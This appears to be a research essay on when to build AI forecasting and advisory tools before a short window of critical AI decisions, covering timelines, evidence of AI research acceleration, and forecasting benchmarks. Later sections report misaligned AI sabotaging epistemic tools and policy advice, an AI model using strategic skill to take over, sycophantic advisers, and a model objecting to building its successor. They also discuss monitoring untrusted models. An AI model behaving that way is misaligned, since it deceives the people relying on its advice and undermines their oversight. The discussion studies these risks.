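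Nobody knows how long the window will be, so we need to average over the possible lengths. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that it lasts 3 months, a 0.4 chance that it lasts 12, and a 0.4 chance that it lasts 60. With a twelve-month lag, the tools reach 32% of decisions on average. Compared with that, a six-month lag adds 24 percentage points (0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 10), and no lag adds 68.

The returns increase as the lag shrinks, which is unusual. Cutting the first six months from the lag adds 24 points and cutting the next six adds 44, of which the last three months contribute 32. Cutting those last three months brings the three-month window within reach, but they may also be the hardest to remove, because they are likely to include the approvals and training that institutions need before anyone can use a new tool. Since nobody will announce in advance when the window opens, having no lag means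 keeping the tools current and in regular use, for years if necessary.

Important decisions may not be spread evenly across the window. If the first government to respond to a dangerous model sets a precedent, early decisions matter more. We can represent this with a rate of important decisions that starts high and falls linearly to zero by the end of the window, which makes the covered share (1 − L/W)². If the rate instead starts at zero and rises linearly, the share is 1 − (L/W)². The averages below use the same probabilities for the three windows.

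| When decisions come | Covered with a 12-month lag | Gain from cutting the lag to 6 months | Gain from cutting it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly early | 26% | 17 points | 74 points |
| Evenly | 32% | 24 points | 68 points |
| Mostly late | 38% | 31 points | 62 points |

When decisions come mostly early, being slightly faster helps less and being ready beforehand helps more.

The model also treats the lag as fixed, although faster AI would shorten part of it. Suppose a twelve-month lag consists of six months of software development and six months of approval and training. If AI makes development six times faster, the lag falls to seven months, and faster coding alone cannot bring it below six. In a fast takeoff, most of the remaining delay would come from steps that happen at human speed.

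### How quickly early work loses value

Starting sooner makes a tool more likely to be in use on time, but it also gives the work longer to go out of date. Work with a half-life of h years keeps a fraction 0.5^(t/h) of its value after t years. If the window opens in five years, work with a one-year half-life, such as prompts tuned to one model's quirks, will keep about 3% of its value until then, and work with a five-year half-life will keep half. How long preparations last is partly an empirical question, and the answer differs between data, tests and scaffolds.

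Suppose the window opens in one year with probability 0.2, in five years with probability 0.4 and in twelve years with probability 0.4. On average, the short-lived work keeps 11% of its value, and nearly nine-tenths of that comes from the one-year case. The longer-lived work keeps 45%, spread much more widely over the three cases. People who build short-lived tools are in effect betting that the window will open early. The bet can still be good because, as Cotton-Barratt argues, so few others will have prepared for that case. If the window opens late, it would have taken less effort to wait and build the tools with better models.

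A short lag can also leave a large gap in capability. If a capability doubles every three months, people using a system that is six months out of date have only a quarter of what is available. Recent measurements of AI progress come close to this rate. METR tracks the length of the longest software tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length doubled about every seven months on METR's original estimate, but about every three and a half months among newer models. A six-month delay leaves users behind by a factor of 1.8 at the old rate and 3.3 at the newer one.

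An agency that takes six months to approve each model might have to question a company whose staff use models that can do tasks over three times as long as the agency's own models can. The difference in the quality of advice may be much smaller, since a model that can write much longer programs may be only slightly better at estimating probabilities. But purchasing rules that caused little trouble when software changed every few years would now keep the agency permanently behind the companies it oversees.

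### Which timelines to plan for

Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) compares how much effort achieves in worlds where AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each timeline is.

In the 2027 world, a current American front-runner probably leads, governments have adopted little AI, and takeoff is probably fast because improvements in software drive it. By 2035, governments and companies have had a decade to get used to AI at least as good as today's, and its effects on public debate, good and bad, are already visible. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and takeoff is probably slower still. Forethought expects later takeoffs to be slower partly because AI is likely to automate software improvement, the fastest feedback loop, before chip design and production.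 Also, if each improvement in AI is harder to find, takeoff starts later and takes longer.

The note divides a project's benefits into two kinds. Takeover impact is how much the project reduces the risk of AI takeover, multiplied by the value of the future without one. Trajectory impact is how much the project improves that future, multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. A project that cuts takeover risk by two percentage points therefore does less good if a world that avoids takeover is likely to fall under a dictatorship.

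Two contributors estimated the value of a future without takeover by multiplying their guessed probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding failures of moral reflection or bargaining. Both got the highest value for 2035, about 30–50% above 2027 and 55–90% above 2045. One contributor's guesses for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the 0.14 given in the note, which lowers the upper end of the 55–90% range to about 75%. The ranking stays the same, but Forethought warned that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have changed it.

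On these figures, someone should focus on the 2027 world if they could reduce takeover risk there by 30–50% more than in the 2035 world. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. It is less convinced that funders do, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly.

Forethought treats better societal epistemics as trajectory work, which improves a future in which people keep control. It thinks people are more likely to keep control on longer timelines, because they will have invested more money in safety and learned more about it, and a slower takeoff will give them longer to react. It could not tell whether the achievable improvement would be larger or smaller on longer timelines. Based on the higher chance of avoiding takeover, it tentatively concludes that this work has the most leverage on timelines of ten years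 or more.

This is only a mild reason to neglect short timelines. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% on short timelines and 85% on long ones, the same improvement is worth about 1.4 times as much on long timelines. A modest advantage favoring short timelines would cancel that, and the median guess in Cotton-Barratt's exercise was that the amount of other work done would differ tenfold. Forethought also expects people in AI safety to have less influence over AI projects on long timelines, particularly if a government or a Chinese company leads.

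How a tool is classified also affects which timeline advice applies to it. If Finnveden is right that most takeover risk comes from unforced errors, a tool that helps a company judge a safety claim also has takeover impact, and Forethought finds that takeover work has the highest leverage on timelines of two to ten years. Forethought's advice about long timelines better fits tools that help a whole society withstand propaganda or think through moral questions.

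The coverage model gives a different reason to look at mid-range timelines. Longer timelines probably bring a longer window, and also a shorter lag because institutions will already be used to AI. The following figures are invented and assume that early work can always remove six months of lag. In the 2027 world, the window is six months and the lag falls from twelve months to six, so coverage stays at 0%. In the 2035 world, the window is eighteen months and the lag falls from nine months to three, so coverage rises from 50% to 83%. In the 2045 world, the window is five years and the lag falls from six months to zero, so coverage rises from 90% to 100%.

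In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord gives a median of 2038 for the arrival of transformative AI, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away. He argues against picking one plausible date and planning as if it were certain. He also argues against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until events are under way, when only the bluntest responses remain. He recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge against early arrival, because that is when the world would be least prepared. But he thinks people already working on AI risk may be hedging so strongly that they are betting on early arrival.

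Ord gives roughly a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a project that needs five years to pay off keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), a summary of a later interview, puts the loss at 20% or even 50%, which a project with ten times the impact would easily outweigh. Founding an institute to audit epistemic tools might be such a project. Ord wants individuals to specialise rather than hedge, so that somebody is working on every plausible timeframe.

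The size of the discount depends on whose timelines one uses. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Anyone who agrees with him and needs a tool in use before then should expect a five-year project to finish too late more often than not. Ord's advice about the overall portfolio applies under either short or long timelines, but the right mix within the portfolio depends on which timelines one expects. His advice is also easier to follow for tools than for careers, because one small team can build a disposable forecasting interface for 2027 while another collects data that will still be useful in 2035.

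### How fast AI research is moving

The weight given to short and long windows should depend on the evidence, and 2026 produced a lot of it. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. At Google, the share of new code written by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The Chinese business site Huxiu reported in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) that AI completed 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind by September. But only 11.9% of requests to merge code were fully autonomous, meaning people gave instructions fewer than three times.

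Progress doesn't necessarily get much faster when AI writes most of the code. In the other 88.1% of cases, people still had to set the direction, correct the work repeatedly or rewrite core parts. Huxiu also notes that AI can't easily speed up training a large model, which takes months, or building data centres, which takes years. These steps limit the overall pace however quickly AI writes code.

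Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gives AI more credit. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) connects this with a run of four Gemini 4 models. But a run of releases doesn't show how large each improvement was, and AI may do much of the work on each model without speeding up overall progress if computing power or human judgement limits the pace.

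The most striking evidence of acceleration is OpenAI's data on pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity), which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist published the data in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), covers 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

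A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the steep fall has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this is right, the fall reflects delayed progress arriving together, followed by a few rapid increases in scale, and the slope should flatten. gw treats this as the default hypothesis and doesn't claim to know it is true. Models released in 2027 should help settle the question.

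Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The loss data also break from their trend when two broader capability indices do not. In a note of 5 December, METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

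Earlier signs of acceleration were also uneven. The research group Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time developers began relying heavily on reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026) found a similar split in public records of discoveries, with clear changes of pace in mathematics and software vulnerabilities but none in algorithmic optimisation, the area closest to AI research. METR called the lack of change in optimisation somewhat puzzling, given how well AI systems had done on individual optimisation problems.

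Measures of productivity are harder to interpret. In July, METR (2026) cited self-reported gains of about twofold in one of its own studies and about fourfold at Anthropic. Both sources attached strong warnings to these figures. Anthropic also reported an eightfold rise in the amount of code its staff merged. An entry in METR's *Notes* (2026) argues that under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents alone more than double an individual researcher's output.

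In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updates strongly towards earlier full automation but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. An explosion needs better AI to supply more research labour, more labour to raise total research effort, and more effort to produce better AI. He thinks recent evidence greatly strengthens the case for the first step. On whether labour alone can raise total effort, he notes that a speed-up of about twofold has already happened without computing power holding it back. This rules out the most extreme claims about bottlenecks, though computing power could still become the limit a bit later.

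A related worry is that many improvements in training methods pay off only at larger scales, so research might slow if companies could not keep scaling up their training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, concludes that this would slow a software-driven intelligence explosion, but probably only a little. His conclusion depends on a guess about how AI companies measure algorithmic progress, and he asks them to publish the data needed to check it.

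Suppose this evidence justifies raising the probability of a three-month window from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowering that of a five-year window from 0.4 to 0.2. In the coverage model, cutting the lag from twelve months to six now adds 22 points instead of 24, so the case for a modest speed-up hardly changes. Cutting it from twelve months to zero adds 84 points instead of 68. Faster takeoff therefore mainly strengthens the case for tools that people already use before the window opens.

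### If people slow development down

The length of the window is partly a choice. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sharing Anthropic's own loss data and offering to work on shared measures. Huxiu reports that Dario Amodei made a more specific proposal, that developers be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model to research the next generation.

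In the coverage model, slowing development and preparing tools can work together even when neither works alone. With a three-month window and a twelve-month lag, two 90-day delays would extend the window to about nine months, which is still too short. Halving the lag to six months without any delay would also achieve nothing. Doing both would let people make a third of the decisions with the tools.

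Limits of this kind may gain less time than they appear to. Lorica relays two of Anthropic's concerns about a limit on pretraining: it would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the delay to find better ways to train models.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, proposes a much longer delay, with the United States and China agreeing to a verified slowdown of about a decade. In a 120-month window, a twelve-month lag would still leave 90% of decisions covered, and halving the lag would add only five percentage points. A successful slowdown would make hurrying much less important, but Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo and his colleagues give this scenario, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. Leaders would also have to decide whether to sign such an agreement before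 they had the extra time it would provide.

If an agreement collapsed, they could have less time than before. Computing power would keep accumulating during the slowdown, and Kokotajlo warns that a renewed race might have ten or even a hundred times as much. His plan therefore requires that, if the deal breaks down, the parties destroy the data centres built since it began.

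## Whether better reasoning tools can come before more dangerous capabilities

Early work can also matter because it can change the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose AI can design dangerous viruses from March and effective countermeasures from June. Bringing the countermeasures forward by two months shortens the exposed period from three months to one, and bringing them forward by four removes it. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* argues that small speed-ups could change the order when AI progress is fast. Its examples include automating safety research early enough to keep up with automated capabilities research, and improving information security so that powerful models are harder to steal.

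Speeding up a protective tool by a few months helps more when the tool and the danger are likely to arrive close together. Suppose the tool could arrive anywhere from 12 months before the danger to 24 months after it, with every gap equally likely. It has a 33% chance of coming first, and a three-month speed-up raises that to 42%. Now suppose the two arrive closer together because both depend on the same general models, with the tool anywhere from three months early to six months late. It still has a 33% chance of coming first, but the same speed-up raises that to 67%.

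A forecasting or policy-analysis tool could arrive in time to help with one danger but too late for another. In *Project ideas*, Finnveden wanted AI advice on how nations could coordinate an intelligence explosion and what to do if destructive technology becomes cheap. He thought it unclear whether AI would be able to analyse such questions before it could cause the problems they are about.

Delaying dangerous capabilities would change the order just as well as speeding up reasoning tools. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) favours speeding up the tools, because a team can do that without anyone else's agreement and few people will object. If one developer holds back a dangerous capability, another may supply it.

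### Three paths to advanced AI

In December 2025, Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* described three paths AI development could take, each calling for different work now.

On the first path, a silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement. The world then faces superintelligence with much the same institutions as today. People who expect this should prepare to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown. They can leave most other problems until superintelligent AI can help.

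In a turbocharged economy, AI agents take on larger and larger tasks in many industries, and people learn by trial and error how to manage them. Some people become enormously rich while many lose their jobs. The intelligence explosion comes later, when AI is a much bigger political issue, so it seems more realistic to make plans that rely on strong political will. But governments may have fallen behind private groups by then, and someone should plan for governments losing control or no longer serving their citizens.

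On the third path, epistemics first, AI becomes part of how people ordinarily find information, make decisions and coordinate before more autonomous systems arrive. People who use the right tools understand their situation better than anyone can today, so they can avoid large unforced errors. On this path, it makes sense to lay the groundwork now for ambitious coordination, rely less on plans that assume today's ways of making collective decisions, and prepare for AI assistants that mislead large numbers of people.

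Forethought thinks people can influence which path the world takes, because funders and developers choose which technologies to invest in and which to help people adopt. This works best for tools that contribute little to superintelligence. Automated negotiation, for example, could bring powerful AI closer by adding to excitement about AI, or delay it by drawing talented people away from other AI work. According to the *Appendices*, the expected net effect is very small.

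The best case for betting on the silent path anyway has two parts. Progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, may be too fast or too sudden for other uses of AI to spread first. AI safety researchers may also have unusual influence on this path, because few others would be paying attention and the stakes would be extreme.

Forethought replies that technology rarely advances in large jumps, so systems that fall short of AGI should already be able to change a lot. This answers the worry about suddenness well but the worry about speed less well, since steady progress can still be faster than people adopt new tools. Forethought also notes that smartphones, navigation apps and automated translation went from niche to widespread in less than a decade. Even that pace would be far too slow for a twelve-month crunch time. Its better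 examples are of tools that need few new users. Journalists could consult automated forecasts and pass them on to millions of readers, and email providers built spam filters into programs that people already used.

On influence, Forethought replies that the specific projects people propose for the silent path often seem underwhelming, though it admits this is subjective. It also sees extra leverage in working on early changes, whichever path the world is on, because people can predict those changes better and nobody can go back and work on them later.

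Events have already departed from the silent path in one respect, since about a billion people were using chatbots at least weekly when the article came out. But the advice for that path depends mainly on whether the bodies that make the crucial decisions have changed, and when AI research becomes fully automated, those bodies could still be working much as they did in 2020.

Getting epistemic tools first could also go badly. A reader replying to a summary of the article by Lizka Vaintrob imagined an authoritarian government gaining superior strategic insight before anyone else and using it to make its power permanent, perhaps without the public ever learning that the technology exists. Vaintrob shared the worry and agreed that it matters who gets access first.

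### Unlucky orderings

Cotra warned 80,000 Hours about what she called "unlucky orderings" of capabilities. In her extreme case, AI becomes extremely good at AI research but remains bad at everything else, even at very similar safety research. Its only skill might be making later systems learn from fewer examples. People could then know for six months or a year that superintelligence was coming, yet have no AI that could help them prepare.

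Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, saw a tension in this, since an AI with one narrow skill cannot take over or invent weapons. By the time AI is dangerous, he reasoned, it should be broadly capable and therefore useful. Cotra answered that the narrow system might find, almost by blind search, a training method that produces general superintelligence very quickly, in which case useful advisers and uncontrollable AI would arrive at nearly the same time.

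A milder version seems more likely, because Cotra expects AI for reasoning and policy to lag behind AI for research and coding. Her friends in technical safety research were getting large speed-ups from AI, while it helped her much less with grant decisions and strategy. AI could therefore become useful for alignment research before the most dangerous capabilities arrive, but too late for policy design or negotiation.

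Her remedy, having AI researchers work on the skills AI still lacks, could work in this milder case but not in the extreme one. It would also use up part of the decision window. Cotra adds that a slowdown could still allow some progress, and that letting AI advance somewhat further might be worth it if developers can direct more of the gains towards protective skills such as defence against pandemics.

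Anthropic's internal data show a similar imbalance within AI research. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, reports a test in which models rewrite a small training program to make it run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

Anthropic also tested judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best November 2025 model's answer 51% of the time and the best April 2026 model's answer 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred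 the models' answers only about 20% of the time.

So judgement was improving, but more slowly than the ability to carry out a well-defined task. Anthropic has released stronger models since. The test also covered only research decisions with known outcomes, which makes them easier to judge than most decisions about treaties or regulation.

Cybersecurity shows that a protective capability can arrive on time and still leave people exposed. According to Anthropic, its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a project to secure important systems. Defenders were then limited mainly by how fast they could patch the flaws. Similarly, an AI could quickly identify a mistake in a safety policy, but the policy could still take months to change.

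### Advisers that recommend stopping

Good reasoning tools might also change the order in which capabilities arrive by persuading people to hold back the dangerous ones. Ben Goldhaber argues in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* that trustworthy AI advisers could offer a way out of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. If such an explosion really is dangerous, the advisers would recognise this and advise against it, and people could coordinate around their advice.

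Goldhaber doesn't want anyone to design the advisers to favour a pause. They could be widely trusted only if nobody had fixed the answer beforehand, and they might conclude that development should go ahead. He imagines the advice working in two ways. Members of the public could learn that people everywhere had reached the same conclusion, and demand a halt together. Governments tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects could see more clearly where that would lead, and look for a stable agreement.

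All of this requires advisers that reason honestly. Models tend to tell users what they want to hear, so an executive who hopes to continue could easily get an adviser's approval. Goldhaber wants advisers to act more like good doctors, who look after a patient's health even when the patient would prefer different advice. He concedes that it may be too hard to check whether strategic advice is wise.

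Developers also have to avoid training away a model's concern about AI risks. A company that profits from building more powerful AI has a reason to train its models to play down those risks, and it could do so unintentionally. For example, if a model objects to working on its successor, training it to be more cooperative might suppress both the objection and the assessment of risk behind it.

Finally, users have to follow similar advice. In the earlier example of two companies, an adviser that convinces only one of them changes nothing. Likewise, if cautious people follow one model's advice and risk-takers follow another's, the cautious group may slow down while the other races ahead.

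Agreement may not be enough either. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus among US AI developers that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need with White House officials. These developers had reached that view without waiting for wise AI advisers, but they still had no way to act on it together.

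Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that earlier arms-control arrangements took decades to build. AI advisers could still help persuade unconvinced governments and voters that an agreement is needed, but the companies may need tools to verify an agreement more urgently than further advice to make one.

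### Whether good judgement brings dangerous capabilities with it

In *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach* (2026), Wei Dai, who writes on LessWrong, proposes making AI better at high-level strategy so that it can help people bring about a global pause in recursive self-improvement. He had previously concentrated on making AI better at philosophy, but now thinks strategy may be significantly easier to improve, because the goal is clearer and AI can start with simpler kinds of strategy that are easier to train. The plan could backfire if the AI is misaligned, since better strategy would also help it take over.

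In a comment on Dai's post, Goldhaber predicted that strategic skill would mostly improve along with general capabilities, but that shared, trusted reasoning would not, because it depends on people auditing systems, validating their advice and building institutions. If he is right, early work on strategic skill would add little, and most of the opportunity is in making advice that people can check and share.

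Dai has also asked Goldhaber whether good reasoning in fields such as philosophy and long-term strategy requires AI that learns from examples as efficiently as people do. Current AI learns much less from each example and makes up for it with enormous amounts of data, so it is weak in these fields, where data and feedback are scarce. AI that learned as efficiently as people would probably be far more capable at everything else too. If good reasoning does require such AI, people working on better reasoning could produce it before anyone is ready for it.

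Goldhaber agreed that good reasoning could outpace general capabilities only if something changed, and saw three options. Developers could make AI more data-efficient, invest heavily in collecting data and feedback on judgement in fields without clear answers, or use elaborate scaffolds to get better reasoning from existing models. He thought systems that combine several AI agents were less likely to improve the underlying models directly. He hoped a competition then under way would produce prototypes, but had no examples ready of projects to collect the data on judgement.

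Dai fears the first option, which is close to the narrow skill in Cotra's worst case. The other two are safer, but they could also contribute to general AI progress. A dataset of good strategic decisions could also train an AI to plan research, and a scaffold that catches bad arguments could help it choose experiments. Forethought proposes weighing the benefit of having an application earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if general AI progress came later. By that test, a program that traces the sources of a claim looks much safer than a general adviser on strategy.

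An AI adviser might also work against its users. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a misaligned AI would have an incentive to undermine efforts to make people more rational, because they might then realise that it was probably misaligned. Wiblin had suggested that misalignment is mainly a problem when people ask AI to do alignment research, but Cotra thought it was equally a problem for epistemic tools and pandemic defences, since an AI that hoped to take over would want people to do badly at all of them.

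She is fairly optimistic that monitoring and other controls can get useful work out of early systems that nobody fully trusts. But checking everything slows the work, and checking too little gives the AI room to sabotage it. Subtle sabotage would be especially hard to notice in policy advice, where even honest answers are hard to verify. This is a reason to build tools early, on weaker models that are less able to deceive people, and to keep them for checking what later models recommend.

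### Whether early gains and losses compound

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) argues that whether better reasoning tools arrive before more dangerous capabilities could have lasting effects, because collective reasoning reinforces itself. Good information and tools help people recognise what would improve their thinking further, while bad information makes it harder for people to see what is wrong and fix it. Finnveden made the pessimistic half of this argument in 2024, suggesting that people in a bad enough information environment might lack the judgement to leave it.

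AI also creates feedback loops. Developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so errors can carry over, and early products shape what users expect and demand. But keeping a population misinformed has always taken a lot of effort and willing helpers, and people adapt when they notice deception. Forethought worries that AI will greatly reduce that effort and change the environment faster than people can adapt.

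Its historical examples are not enough to support the argument. The Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment fit the pattern, since better methods and open criticism made further discoveries easier. But printing, trade and growing wealth also supported learning then, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from good reasoning reinforcing itself. A fair test would also include places such as ancient Alexandria, where scholarship flourished for centuries and then declined.

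Forethought's examples of bad reasoning that perpetuates itself are cults that separate members from sceptical friends and family, and Scientology, which treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. These show that a closed group can protect false beliefs, but a whole society is much harder to close off. Soviet propaganda and the tobacco industry's lobbying, which the article cites elsewhere as examples of deliberate distortion, are better comparisons. Both did damage for decades, but the official Soviet account of history was discredited within a few years once censorship loosened, and the tobacco companies eventually lost the argument about smoking and cancer.

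This history is better evidence that distortions are corrected slowly than that they are locked in permanently. Slow correction would still make it matter whether better reasoning tools arrive before more dangerous capabilities. If the main decisions about AI fall within two years, a distortion that takes twenty years to correct will affect all of them.

Compounding matters more on long timelines. Suppose an early improvement in public reasoning either grows or fades by 20% a year. After one year, the effect is 1.2 or 0.8 times its original size, so it is worth having either way. After ten years, it is about six times its original size or about a tenth. Forethought gives no estimate of the rate and says it hasn't explored the question deeply.

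The paper suggests that runaway decline may be more likely than runaway improvement. People could drift into separate AI-filtered bubbles before employers or regulators respond, whereas tools that trace a claim's source would help mainly because such records are hard to fake. If that is right, preventing a misleading system from becoming the standard may matter more than introducing a good one a few months earlier.

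## How far general AI progress supplies reasoning tools by default

According to the redundancy argument, good reasoning tools would arrive just as soon without early work on them, because companies are already improving general AI as fast as they can and better reasoning comes with it.

One reason to expect general AI progress to supply reasoning tools by default is that computation tends to beat built-in expertise, a pattern the computer scientist Rich Sutton called the "bitter lesson" in a 2019 essay. Chess programs full of expert strategy lost to programs that searched more positions, and something similar happened in Go and speech recognition. General language models have since taken over much of the work of specialised language software. One chatbot can now translate, summarise and answer questions, tasks that each had their own systems and specialists ten years ago.

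In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden predicted that future forecasting systems would rely on a capable model that looked up how often similar events had occurred only when that helped. They would not follow fixed steps, such as estimating that frequency before searching the news.

Developers also have a commercial reason to improve reasoning, since a model that weighs evidence badly is less useful to the programmers and analysts who pay for it. Automated research could then make the remaining work quick. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden, in their article for Forethought, expect AI to take on product design, engineering, experiments and even the choice of direction, so that a large computing budget is enough to get a lot of development done. If building a tool this way takes weeks, a team that spent two years building the same tool by hand has gained only the period before the automated version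 overtook it.

Forecasting is a good test of whether general AI progress supplies reasoning tools by default, because anyone can score forecasts once the outcomes are known. Those scores also make the test easy to pass, since developers can train models against them. General progress could therefore easily produce good forecasts without producing good advice on treaties, which is harder to score. If it doesn't produce good forecasts, however, it is unlikely to produce good advice.

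### Scoring a forecast

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance that an event will happen. One outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was right, but over many questions, events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

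Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs contests between people and AI programs ("bots"), uses a logarithmic score. When it compares a team of bots with a team of professional forecasters, the bots' score on a question that resolves yes is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability).

Suppose the professionals give an event an 80% chance and the bots give it 70%. If the event happens, the bots score −13. If it doesn't, they score +41, because they gave that outcome 30% and the professionals gave it 20%. If 80% was the right probability, the bots lose about 2.6 points on average. Metaculus ranks bots against each other with a peer score, which compares each bot with all the others in the same way.

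### Bots and professionals on Metaculus

The table shows how teams of the best bots have done against teams of professionals. The figures up to spring 2026 come from *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), and the latest score is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Contest | Bots' average score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
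| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6.0 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave about 18% less probability than the professionals to what happened. At −0.26, the shortfall is about 0.3%. But the summer result does not establish a tie, because either side could be about six points better within the table's interval, which is calculated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935.

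In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten bots for the team by their results on the other questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments, while the bots had 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' answers. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. All the questions resolved by the end of May, so every forecast covered less than five months.

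The professionals did better on 64% of the shared questions, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. By summer, professionals took only six of the top ten individual places, including the first four.

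In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). No AI had won the Cup before. First place depends partly on luck when there are so many entrants, so the number of bots near the top is better evidence of AI forecasting skill. On 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

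### ForecastBench and the market price

ForecastBench, a separate public test, scores forecasts with a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. It converts the result into an index on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A program uses databases to generate the other half, such as whether an economic indicator will rise.

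In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model (lower is better), and a straight-line projection suggested parity in November 2026. Parity probably came sooner, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between several systems and superforecasters in July 2026. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

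The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds, because 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the AI systems answered different questions later. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions and 521 of their database questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Another difficulty is that forecasters on ForecastBench see the market price for each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that submitting this price unchanged would earn an index score of 70.9, compared with 75.6 for superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than submitting the price unchanged. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came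 closest.

ForecastBench's own simple models score 68.1 with the market price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. These models have no access to news, so a well-equipped system's score would drop less without the price. Still, there is usually no market on how a particular government would respond to a particular company's decision, so a high score on ForecastBench may be a poor guide to how well AI would forecast that response.

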